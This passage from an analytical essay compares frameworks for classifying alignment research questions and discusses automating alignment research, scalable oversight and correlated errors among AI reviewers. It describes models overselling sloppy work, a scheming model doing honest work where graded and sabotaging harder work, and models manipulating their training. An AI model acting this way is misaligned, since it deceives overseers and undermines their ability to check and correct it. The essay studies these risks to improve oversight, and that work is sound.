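Some philosophers and policy researchers think "wicked problem" is a bad category for any subject. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, Arrhenius and Roussos argue that Rittel and Webber contrasted social policy with a false picture of science. They point out that natural scientists also have problems that are hard to define or lack a clear test. One of their examples is equilibrium climate sensitivity, roughly how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The question is technical, but the answer matters so much morally and politically that disagreements between climate modellers take on some of the complexity of a social problem.

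They also accuse Rittel and Webber of ignoring what social scientists can find out. In 2019 Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for field experiments on reducing poverty, the problem Rittel and Webber had used to explain wickedness.

Part of this criticism is mistaken. Rittel and Webber called their own contrast a "cartoon", so they knew they were simplifying. And a field experiment can show whether free school meals raise attendance, but not whether a government should spend the money on meals or on pensions. Their claim that planners have no opportunity to learn by trial and error is harder to defend, because economists have since learned a good deal by trying policies on some people and not on others. The claim is also too strong for much of AI. The flattering version of GPT-4o was far easier to withdraw than a motorway would have been to remove,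 though developers might not get a second chance with a scheming model.

The other main charge is that the concept is vague. Arrhenius and Roussos say that on a broad reading of the ten properties all social problems are wicked, and on a narrow reading almost none are. For example, the lack of a stopping rule, read broadly, applies to any job that someone could do better with more time, including writing a computer program. Read narrowly, it excludes every problem for which the parties have agreed on a target, such as halving road deaths.

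Arrhenius and Roussos conclude that "wicked" is only a "dramatic label", without clear conditions for its use or clear consequences for research. They think the label has made it harder to see how to solve the problems it describes. In alignment research, someone might declare the whole subject wicked and stop looking for its solvable parts.

Survey evidence supports the narrow reading. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* reports that policy experts saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of wicked problems. It concludes that the concept isn't useful for sorting problems strictly, although knowing whether a problem has a particular attribute can still help people understand it. The experts may be wrong about the problems, but their answers suggest that a problem can have some of the ten properties without having the rest. So we can't infer from D's lack of a safe, decisive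 test that it has no correct answer.

Hoppe and Turnbull make a more basic objection in *The politicality of problem structuring*, where they argue that wickedness is not a property of problems. They see a problem as someone's judgement that a situation falls short of what it ought to be. People revise such judgements, so the same group of problems may look unstructured now and structured later. Any situation can appear wicked if people question it thoroughly and have no accepted way to reduce either their uncertainty or their political differences. The pair's earlier *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018) describes how policy workers cope in practice by dividing a problem into smaller questions, closing some with partial answers so that they can act, and keeping others open, while negotiating with people who disagree.

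This is close to Simon's account of design, and Hoppe and Turnbull use "ill-structured" and "wicked" interchangeably. But the distinction is worth keeping, because a problem can be ill-structured without involving a conflict of values. A couple who agree about everything can still give an architect an ill-structured problem, since nobody knows yet what the house should be like. A conflict of values arises only if, say, the neighbours object to losing their view.

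Hoppe and Turnbull also give some support to Rittel and Webber's moral charge. They observe that people in power tend to favour structured problems, and that governments sometimes impose a definition of a problem that other groups reject. A company that wants AI agents to do its alignment research has a similar motive, since a question whose answers can be scored is much easier to automate than one that people disagree about.

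### Wickedness as a matter of degree

Giving up the idea that every problem is either wicked or tame answers much of this criticism. Gruetzemacher already treated the ten properties as an aid to judgement, not a set of tests. He preferred the policy researcher Brian Head's 2008 proposal to rate problems on complexity, uncertainty and disagreement over values, and to call a problem wicked if it scores highly on all three.

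Hoppe and Turnbull use two scales, which measure how certain people are about the relevant knowledge and how far they agree on norms and values. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, turns a version of this scheme into a diagnostic for AI projects, with an example of each combination:

| | People agree on the goals | People disagree on the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes well understood** | Turning the turbines in a wind farm to produce the most energy | Using cameras to catch poachers, when the cameras also record local people |
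| **Causes poorly understood** | Predicting how a coral reef will respond to restoration | Using AI to manage fertiliser, water and pests on farms |

Only the farming example is fully wicked. Large agricultural companies see such farming as a gain in efficiency, while smallholders see it as a threat to their livelihoods, and nobody knows how decades of it would affect the soil, wildlife and the land market.

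Pérez-Ortiz suggests different methods for each combination. Standard machine learning is enough for the turbines. For the cameras, analysts should set out the trade-offs between goals instead of combining them into one score. For the reef, they should test how well their predictions hold up in conditions unlike those of the past. Projects like the farming one need all of these methods, as well as continued monitoring and a way to withdraw the system. Pérez-Ortiz also mentions a 2017 typology by Alford and Head, which adds divergence between stakeholders as a separate consideration and is useful when politics or institutions are the main source of difficulty.

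She writes about environmental problems and says that AI safety research deals with a different class of risks. Still, her diagnostic helps with alignment questions because it separates D from E. D resembles the reef, since people broadly agree they don't want a scheming model but don't know how to interpret the evidence. E resembles the poaching cameras when people know what an assistant will do but disagree about whether it should. It is more like the farming example if nobody can predict how offices will change once every employee has an assistant. Counting how many of the ten properties each question has could give D and E the same score, although they need different kinds of work.

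The diagnostic does miss one reason that trial and error is unsafe for D. Biologists can try a restoration method on a small patch of reef and lose little if it fails, but a test that let a scheming model act freely would be dangerous. Pérez-Ortiz attributes the absence of safe trial and error to uncertain knowledge combined with disputed values, yet complete agreement about values wouldn't make that test any safer. For alignment questions, one would have to ask separately whether a failed attempt could do serious harm.

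Treating wickedness as a matter of degree is still vague, because no one has said how much disagreement puts a problem in the right-hand column. But it lets people argue about knowledge, values and the consequences of error separately, which is harder with a single label.

### What an AI agent could contribute

A more capable agent may be able to solve a problem that is difficult only because people lack knowledge. In *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, Levine separates this obstacle from two others, values and legitimacy. Conventional studies struggle with a school system because it has so many particular features and connections to the rest of society. Levine wonders whether a very large language model could do better. Even if it could, that wouldn't establish what schools ought to achieve or give the model the right to decide.

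Whether an agent's ability could settle E depends on what kind of question E is. If moral questions have correct answers, an agent might work them out, perhaps with less bias than a person. Levine considers utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare, as a rule a computer could apply. But philosophers haven't agreed on that rule or any other, and he doubts that good moral reasoning works like an algorithm. So people who disagree about E would probably also disagree about whether the agent had found the right answer.

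Suppose instead that whether an answer to E is correct always depends on the judgement of the people involved. Then ability alone can't settle E. For example, two partners might be deciding which of them should give up a job so that the other can move abroad, where the right choice is whichever one they would both accept after talking it over. A brilliant stranger can tell them about salaries, schools and visas, but can't discover the right choice, because the partners still have to decide.

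Rittel and Webber thought much the same about human experts. Handing a decision to professionals may make the reasons and consequences clearer, but it won't necessarily improve the outcome, because experts, too, promote their own ideas of what is good. Rittel and Webber didn't dismiss analysis, but they wanted planning to be an argument in which participants criticise one another's judgements and gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution.

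An agent could contribute a lot to an argument like that. In the dispute over the employee's complaint, it could estimate how many employees would stop asking for help if they knew their employer would hear about it. It could state each party's case more clearly than the party had. It could suggest options nobody had considered, such as helping the employee in confidence and sending the employer a yearly count of complaints without names. LaCroix mentions an existing system, the "Habermas Machine", that tries to approximate democratic deliberation by bringing out competing views so that people can debate and revise them.

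If all three parties accepted the yearly count, that would settle the matter, whoever had thought of it. Some philosophers go further and suggest that a system may count as aligned if the parties accept the procedure for choosing its goals, even if they disagree about the goals. LaCroix thinks this would reduce conflict over who has authority. But he points out that the system might still follow a poor proxy for the chosen goals, and that some parties would have more influence over the procedure than others.

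When Levine asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could resolve wicked problems, both implied that AI models lack the standing to do so. He doesn't find this very reassuring. In his view, an AI model is like a market or a body of law, which turns a huge number of human contributions into results, so it can produce answers to wicked problems as those institutions do. He thinks current models decline only because their developers have so far chosen to make them do so. If that changes, people may accept the answers because they are instant and cheap, and lose the value of making the decisions themselves. People in the office dispute would have another reason for caution, because the developer that trained the agent is one of the three parties.

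## The case for sorting questions by how their answers are checked

People who plan to automate alignment research mostly ask how the answer to a question can be checked, and rarely whether the question is well-posed, ill-structured or wicked. If a laboratory can tell good work from bad, it can train an agent on those judgments, or let the agent make many attempts and keep one that works. Without a reliable check, a more capable agent may only produce more convincing mistakes.

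### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

In 2024 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described a scale that runs from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. As Bowkis and colleagues use the terms, a task is crisp if someone can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

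A fuzzy task can still be easy. Bowkis and colleagues count recognising a bus in a photograph as fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes the answer right. People almost never get it wrong, though, so a developer can train a model on their answers. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike gives examples closer to alignment, such as judging which of two replies is less offensive, or whether a long series of actions by an agent harmed anyone. For now developers can pay people to answer such questions, but he expects that to change. If the agent takes 5,000 steps in software the reviewer has never used, the reviewer may well miss the harm.

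Bowkis and colleagues therefore divide fuzzy tasks again, calling a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Random flaws would matter much less. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge a paper 20% of the time, independently. A majority vote is then wrong only about 6% of the time, and adding reviewers lowers the figure further. But if all five make the same mistakes for the same reason, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

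Training on human verdicts makes systematic flaws more dangerous. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Their verdicts teach the agent to avoid those 90 and give it no reason to avoid the other 10. Eventually the reviewers can't tell its papers from perfect ones. Human scientists also learn what reviewers like, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to face much stronger pressure to win approval.

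They also expect agents to make some mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues might never think to look at the file name. Agents can also produce research so quickly that reviewers have less time for each paper.

Models already show signs of doing worse on work that is harder to check. *Benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks overestimate models' ability because they favour tasks that are easy to score. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models overselling sloppy work, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

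### Carlsmith's three domains

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In the domain he calls "number go up", a single metric shows whether the work succeeded. Much research on making models more capable falls in this domain, and so does some alignment research, such as reducing how often a model cheats on programming tests.

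"Normal science" includes physics, biology and mathematics. Reviewers in these fields ask whether an experiment was well designed or whether a hypothesis fits the data, which is fuzzier than reading a score. Scientists have still made a lot of progress and often agree about it. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which keep testing ideas against data, and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Progress seems harder in fields with less of either. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

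Carlsmith counts many current alignment experiments as normal science, including the one in which training models on insecure code made them misbehave more broadly. These experiments are in some respects easier than experiments in biology, because researchers can read every number inside a model and repeat a test as fast as a computer can run it.

Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work in which neither experiments nor proofs help much, so people can only think about a claim and argue over it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the future and some political debates. Examples in alignment research include descriptions of how AI might become dangerous and proposals that nobody can test yet. Combining many experimental results into an overall safety assessment is also partly conceptual. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of agreement and progress much weaker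 in conceptual domains than in science.

These domains differ in how people can check a result, not in the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A question can also move between domains. For example, speculation about deceptive AI became partly testable once models were capable enough to experiment on.

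A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that normal science depends on conceptual work more than the piece suggests. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating either experiment would give the same number again. One method probably measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells, which is different from reabsorption. Someone has to think of that explanation, because more data alone won't suggest it.

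The reply in the thread is that once someone has suggested the explanation, an experiment can probably test it, so the question still belongs to normal science. The reader answers that this works only for mistakes that someone points out. A person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper overlooks something, but has no comparable way to check a claim that it overlooks nothing. This is a serious problem for safety assessments, because an assessment can list every known way for a test to fail and still omit the one that matters.

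Another reader in the thread calls the three domains a distraction and would rather rank research by how easy it is to verify. According to the reply, ease of verification "is what ultimately matters", but one also needs to know what makes something easy to verify. This is a good reason to keep Carlsmith's domains, because a ranking alone wouldn't help a laboratory decide what to do about the questions whose answers are hardest to verify, while the domains point towards looking for an experiment or a proof.

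### When the direct test is dangerous

Checking can also be difficult because the best test is unsafe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient is a direct test, but the patient may die if the drug fails. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the results may not hold in a body.

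A company that wants an AI system to make money has several options between these extremes. It can score the system on trades with imaginary money, then on trades with real money, and finally on the value of a whole company that the system runs by any legal means. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but an irresponsible company could survive several failures even at the last stage. A company can also score fuzzy tasks indirectly. For example, nobody can say exactly what makes a good document on company culture, but the company can look at the document's effect on profits.

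The direct way to test a method for aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, is to build one with that method and see whether it causes a catastrophe. A safe alternative is to ask people whether the research looks good, but this rewards errors they can't see. Griffin thinks a great deal depends on whether there are useful tests between these two.

Researchers can try a method on weaker models, or on models they have deliberately made misaligned. How much that reveals depends partly on whether models change gradually from one generation to the next, which Griffin lists as a point of disagreement. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* acknowledges that nobody can safely try out techniques on a superintelligence, but argues that safety research isn't drastically different from other research. Engineers can approve a bridge without loading it until it collapses because they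 understand how steel behaves under loads they haven't tried, but alignment researchers have no equally reliable theory of how a method that works on one model will work on a much more capable one.

It seems clearer to treat fuzziness and the lack of safe feedback as separate problems, though Griffin suggests that the second may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. "Would this model copy itself to outside computers if it had the chance?" is a precise question, and experts would agree on the answer after watching it happen, but finding out could be disastrous. Judging whether a philosophy paper is important, by contrast, is fuzzy but endangers nobody.

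### What changes from the older classifications

Neither Griffin nor Bowkis and colleagues compare these ideas with the older classifications, so this comparison is an inference from the definitions. Crispness is close to Simon's first requirement for a well-structured problem, which is a definite test and a mechanical way to apply it. Leike's scale is a little more lenient because it requires verification and agreement among experts but not a mechanical procedure. It also leaves out Simon's other requirements, such as a practical amount of search, so a mathematical conjecture can be perfectly crisp even if nobody proves it for a century.

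Unsafe feedback resembles Rittel and Webber's fourth and fifth properties of wicked problems, that there is no immediate or final test of a solution and that every attempt has lasting consequences. But they thought there was no final test because a policy's effects continue for decades, whereas giving a scheming model the freedom to act might produce a decisive result within a day.

None of the older classifications accounts for systematic errors by the people checking an answer. In Simon's example of an architect, the client will notice if the roof leaks. Rittel and Webber expected the judges of a policy to disagree because their interests differ. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the judges might all agree and be wrong, in which case their agreement would make the question look crisp at first glance.

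The newer scheme also leaves things out, such as whether an answer is unique. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of a tiny network using a clearly defined test, and more than 45,000 explanations passed. An agent that returned any one of them would have met the test without showing which algorithm the network really used.

The scheme also doesn't separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about values, although both can make a task fuzzy. Calling the judges "systematically flawed" assumes that a correct answer exists. If the right way for an office assistant to handle an employee's complaint is whatever the parties would accept, an outsider who calls their shared judgement flawed may just hold different values.

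### Dividing fuzzy research into parts

Simon's architect made designing a house manageable by dividing it into parts that each had their own tests. Many proposals for scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, apply the same idea to checking. In AI debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim in front of a human judge. Suppose one defends a proof with 1,000 steps and the other says that step 612 is wrong. The judge needs to check only that step. If it is wrong, the proof fails, and if the critic can't find a bad step anywhere, the judge has some reason to accept the proof.

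Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for an overall safety assessment, partly because existing methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, and some parts will remain fuzzy. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people and find a test that detects the deception. Someone then has to decide how much they can infer from this about a large new model that may have learned to deceive without anyone intending it. Experts can disagree about that, and a wrong decision could undermine every assessment that cites the experiment.

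Dividing the work still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research. Carlsmith argues that a large team of untrained people hired online would struggle to evaluate a new string theory paper, even if someone split the work into small tasks and let them listen to AI systems debate the paper. Expert physicists might struggle in the same way to evaluate research by a superhuman AI. He thinks evaluation is much easier for research at the level of the best human experts, which is all he wants agents to reach at first.

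The other difficulty is putting the parts back together. People can judge every piece of evidence in a safety assessment correctly and still combine the probabilities wrongly, whereas the conclusion of a proof is sound if every step is.

### Ten studies that share a flaw

Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming in a new model, and each would miss a scheming model with probability 0.3. If the studies are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is

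0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

If instead they share one flaw, so that they all miss a given scheming model or all catch it, the probability is 0.3.

Suppose that one model in ten is a schemer, that other models never show signs of scheming, and that all ten studies of a model find no such signs. If the studies are independent, the probability that the model is a schemer falls to about one in 1.5 million. If they share the flaw, it falls only to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.9), or about 3%. The first study alone would have given the same 3%, so the other nine add no evidence.

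Even a small chance of a shared flaw can account for nearly all of the risk that every study misses a schemer. Suppose each of ten studies still misses 30% of schemers, and there is a 5% chance that all ten fail together for one reason, but they are otherwise independent. The probability that all of them miss a schemer is then about 0.05, more than 8,000 times the figure for fully independent studies. Adding one study without the flaw could lower this probability much more than adding ten with it, since those ten would hardly change it.

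Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", roughly the theory that an AI assistant behaves like a human-like character that training has selected. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong about scheming, but a reviewer reading them one at a time might see no problem except an assumption that the whole field shares.

Some links between studies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same tool to look inside a network, but others don't show up in pairwise comparisons. Suppose three studies each miss half of all schemers, and any two of them both miss a quarter, as independent studies would. The third study could still miss every schemer the other two both miss. A quarter of schemers would then get past all three studies, rather than the expected eighth. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate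 its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't may fail at once.

Human researchers share assumptions and biases too, but copies of one model also share their training and all the numbers that determine their behaviour. A reviewer model from a different company may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from research published in 2014, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

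*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a measure less open to this objection. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. More accurate models may agree more simply because some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and better models are more likely to choose those. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and harder questions didn't seem to explain much of the trend. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent while people come to rely on them more.

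Basing an assessment on a few important studies can reduce the problem, since fewer studies have fewer links between them. But someone has to choose them, and if an agent does, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that an agent could distil a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those and try to predict the original conclusions, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read, but if the original studies shared a false assumption, the new ones could score perfectly by reproducing the resulting mistakes.

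### Leike's case for optimism

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, agrees that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task. He says his team spent much of 2025 on such tasks but made little progress. His best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which the team had correct answers, so its methods had little to improve. Even so, he thinks agents can do a great deal of alignment research before anyone solves this problem.

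One reason is that researchers can already measure progress in many areas. For learning from a weak teacher, they have the performance gap recovered. For finished models, they have automated auditing. An AI agent puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, while another AI model scores what happens. Leike calls this measure very imperfect, but it showed a large improvement in Anthropic's models between May and November 2025, and other evidence supported this result. Where no measure exists, researchers could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, and keep revising it until it is hard to cheat.

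Leike also suggests ways to use agents that are bad at choosing what to investigate. The agents could try many ideas, including ones an expert would reject, and someone could filter the findings afterwards. They could also repeat the most interesting experiments several times. Leike thinks researchers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to do it well. He expects them to be able to read and understand its work because alignment is their own field.

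These suggestions would help most with errors that people can recognise. Calculating the performance gap recovered requires the correct labels, so researchers can measure it only on questions they can already answer. Revising a marking scheme closes the loopholes that somebody notices. Repeating an experiment guards against chance results but not against a mistake in its design, as the two measurements of nerve cells showed. Leike accepts part of this, writing that once people can no longer understand what models are doing, the work will be more like improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust.

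A commenter on Leike's post raises a different objection, that fuzzy judgement isn't a separate part of research that people could find and check. An agent writing code for an experiment decides how to organise it, what to plot and which odd results to mention. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about agents that search for misbehaviour in other models. The agent has to choose which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it sees, even though the task looks crisp.

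On its own, this objection would also apply to human research, which is full of small judgements that nobody checks, most of which make no difference to the conclusion. It is more convincing together with the evidence on correlated errors. If ten human teams each leave out a few odd results, they will probably leave out different ones and someone will notice the discrepancy, whereas ten copies of one model might all leave out the same result. Leike says that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. That may be true, but a decision to ignore a result can take five minutes and still change the conclusion.

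### Training agents for work that people judge badly

If human approval is an unreliable guide to hard-to-supervise tasks, laboratories need another way to train agents for them. They might rely on generalisation, training an agent on tasks people can judge in the hope that its skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. A laboratory could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, a task that is easy to score and seems to require similar knowledge. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict a bad measure. Models' success at writing isn't reassuring either, because people can judge writing reliably even though they can't define what makes it good.

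Carlsmith suggests testing generalisation in steps. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that a model trained on level 2 will do well on level 3. This assumes that the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, and that the model isn't scheming. A scheming model could do honest work on levels 1 and 2, where people can grade it, and sabotage its work on level 3.

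Evidence about generalisation is evidence about the source of an answer. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes verification that focuses on an output from verification that focuses on the process behind it. His essay on automating alignment research gives an example that combines the two, in which a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence, because it could easily make the story up.

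The other hope is that better oversight would make judgements of the task itself more reliable. Anthropic chose the weak-teacher problem for its agents partly for this reason. According to Leike, most alignment research isn't very crisp, and progress on that problem would let agents work on fuzzier questions that people can only weakly supervise.

Researchers can test oversight methods on questions that have known answers but are too hard for the people judging the answers. For example, physicists who don't work on string theory could try to use an AI system to reproduce recent results that were missing from its training data. Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether a method helps people find them. AI agents good at empirical research could run huge numbers of these tests, and he hopes the methods that passed would help people check conceptual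 research. He also expects companies to help develop such methods, because they want AI for other work that is hard to evaluate, such as looking for cancer treatments. But that help may come too late, and companies may settle for less reliable methods because they can usually recover from a bad business plan.

All these tests use questions with known answers, so researchers would still have to judge whether a method that passed them also works on questions whose answers nobody knows. Bowkis and colleagues would also test directly whether agents can combine correlated evidence, by asking them to predict groups of related events. An agent that treated ten linked events as independent would be too confident that they wouldn't all happen together.

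## Five alignment questions under each classification

A research question can do well under one classification and badly under another. The rows of the table below cover Hadamard's three conditions, Simon's six requirements in four groups, Rittel and Webber's properties in three groups, and the newer distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Rittel and Webber's properties describe wicked problems, so the table reverses each one to make "yes" always the easier case. "Unposed" means nobody has specified the data and the admissible answers.

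| | A: training on weak labels | B: inferring a reward | C: finding a network's algorithm | D: estimating the chance of scheming | E: choosing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-posed:** a solution exists | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as one | Unposed | Unposed |
| it is unique | No | No | No, in small networks | Unposed | Unposed |
| it changes continuously with the data | Needs a tie-break first | Needs a tie-break first | Needs a tie-break first | Unposed | Unposed |
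| **Well-structured:** definite, mechanical test | Yes | For fit, not for motive | For small networks | No | No |
| definable space of states and moves | Mostly | Yes, for listed states | For small networks | For answers, not for evidence | No |
| accurate picture of how the world responds | Yes | In simulations | Yes | No | No |
| practicable computation | Yes | In small environments | For small networks | Unknown | Unknown |
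| **Tame:** the parties agree on the goal | Yes | Mostly | Yes | On the estimate, not on what to do about it | No |
| there is a stopping rule or final test | With a target score | For fit | For small networks | No | No |
| a failed attempt does little lasting harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| **Crisp or fuzzy** | Crisp | Crisp for fit, fuzzy for motive | Crisp for small networks | Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Fuzzy |

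Researchers have published only some of these judgements. In work on reward inference, they have called B ill-posed. For C, Méloux and colleagues found many explanations of the same small network. Bowkis and colleagues think that D depends on several tasks that are hard to supervise. Most of the other cells are inferences from the definitions.

### Cells open to dispute

The first cell counts A as having a solution because a test of 1,000 questions allows only 1,001 different scores, so at least one possible training method must reach the highest score that any method reaches. Several methods may tie for that score, which is why A fails on uniqueness. A question that asks instead for a method that recovers 95% of the performance gap may have no solution.

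The other cells for A describe experiments on today's models. If one fails, the researchers lose some computer time. If a company used the winning method to train a system that knew more than its supervisors, the company would have no correct labels to test against, and a failure could do serious harm.

For A, B and C, several answers fit the same data, so a researcher has to deal with uniqueness before applying the continuity condition. That means adding a rule for choosing one answer. Whether the chosen answer changes smoothly or jumps when the data change slightly depends on the rule.

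Whether C has a solution depends on what counts as an algorithm. The network is a procedure, so in a loose sense an answer always exists. But researchers want a procedure that a person could follow, and a large network may not have one. C meets another of Simon's requirements unusually well, an accurate picture of how the world responds. An architect has to predict how a roof will behave in the rain, but a researcher can run the network and observe what it does. The same is true of A.

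Question B divides into two questions. A program can check whether a proposed reward predicts that the driver will take the road past the lake, but not whether she likes the lake.

D has no test, although a probability can in principle be checked. Bowkis and colleagues want the safety assessment to be calibrated, which means that about 2% of the models given a 2% chance of scheming should turn out to be schemers. But developers release few models, and each assessment covers only one. Suppose ten models in a row get an estimate of 2% and none is a schemer. If the estimates are right, the probability of this result is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If the true chance is 10% each time, the probability is still 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Ten clean results are therefore weak evidence about whether the assessors are right or underestimating the risk fivefold, and even this assumes that someone can tell afterwards which models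 were schemers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the word "wicked" to steering many AI systems while they automate AI research and become steadily more capable, a task close to D. It gives three reasons: the requirements are hard to define completely, each attempt changes the problem, and no one can fully test safeguards in advance. It contrasts this task with controlling a single AI system, where it says researchers have made progress. It therefore supports applying "wicked" to the whole chain of assessments, in which each generation of agents assesses the next, more than to a single assessment.

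The cells for E combine several difficulties, which Großmann separates into three. People have to decide what the target should be, find out what people want and what an action will cause, and cope with a target that changes. Only the first is a conflict of values. The second is about facts, though some of them may not exist yet. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to another molecule, which seems harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar binding. The third difficulty explains the "partly" in E's column. A developer can change an office assistant's rules next week, but if years of using such assistants have made people more willing to let AI systems act on their own, changing the rules won't restore their earlier views.

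### Three problems that separate the schemes

The Riemann hypothesis shows that a definite answer and a perfect test may do little to help solve a problem. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part 1/2. This is either true or false and doesn't depend on measurements that might contain errors, so it clearly meets Hadamard's conditions. By 2025 there was also a mechanical test for a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a library for the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer.

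The hypothesis had been open for 167 years when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) explains that the proof was released as Lean code, without a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved exactly matched the one stated in Mathlib, and several separately written programs checked the proof. These checks took about a day.

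The problem had lacked a practicable search. It may also have needed ideas that nobody could have listed in advance, which would make it ill-structured by Simon's stricter reading. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He says he started in an easier area of mathematics and steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with an important suggestion near the end.

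Reward inference is an ill-posed problem, but a machine can work on it and a researcher can score the result. The researcher writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, and shows a program only the agent's behaviour. The program infers a reward. The researcher then trains a second agent on the inferred reward and measures how much of the original reward it collects. Suppose the agent is a driver whose true reward is 1 for turning onto a lake road, and the program infers a reward of 10 for turning onto the road and −10 for leaving it. The second agent takes the same route as the first, so the program gets a perfect score even though it inferred the wrong reward. Medical imaging is also an ill-posed problem, and computers solve it routinely.

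A precise and checkable procedure can still involve a conflict of values. Großmann mentions a 2016 project to remove bias from the word associations that a program had learned from text. The researchers removed the link between "female" and "receptionist" but kept the one with "queen". A program can remove links and measure the result exactly, but a person has to decide which links are harmful stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning.

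So a question's place in one scheme doesn't determine its place in another. In practice the weaknesses may occur together, as they do for D and E, which do badly in almost every row. We can't tell how common that is from five questions chosen for their variety.

### The problem, its wording and its solver

The three schemes classify different things. Hadamard classified a mathematical statement together with its data. Simon classified a problem relative to whoever has to solve it, and Rittel and Webber classified a situation, including the people it affects. So one person might call part of alignment well-posed and another might call it wicked, even if they agree on the facts.

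Hadamard's choice has merit because small changes in wording can change a question's category. "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" has one answer, while "Find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" has infinitely many, since anyone can lengthen a proof with unnecessary steps. A yes-or-no question about a measured quantity can also fail on continuity when a question asking for the quantity does not. If a company asks whether its model makes fewer than one error in 1,000 replies, the answer changes from yes to no when the measured rate rises from 0.00099 to 0.00101, but if it asks for the rate, the answer changes by only 0.00002.

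But classifying only the statement of a problem can hide its hardest part. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) gives a formal version of the alignment problem that begins with an "alignment verifier", a function that takes any sequence of events and returns 1 if it is aligned with human interests and 0 if it isn't. The problem is to determine whether a given reward function is aligned with the verifier, within two tolerances. In the strictest version, where both tolerances are zero, no way of maximising the reward may lead to catastrophe. This is a precise question about the reward function, but whoever writes the verifier must already have answered E.

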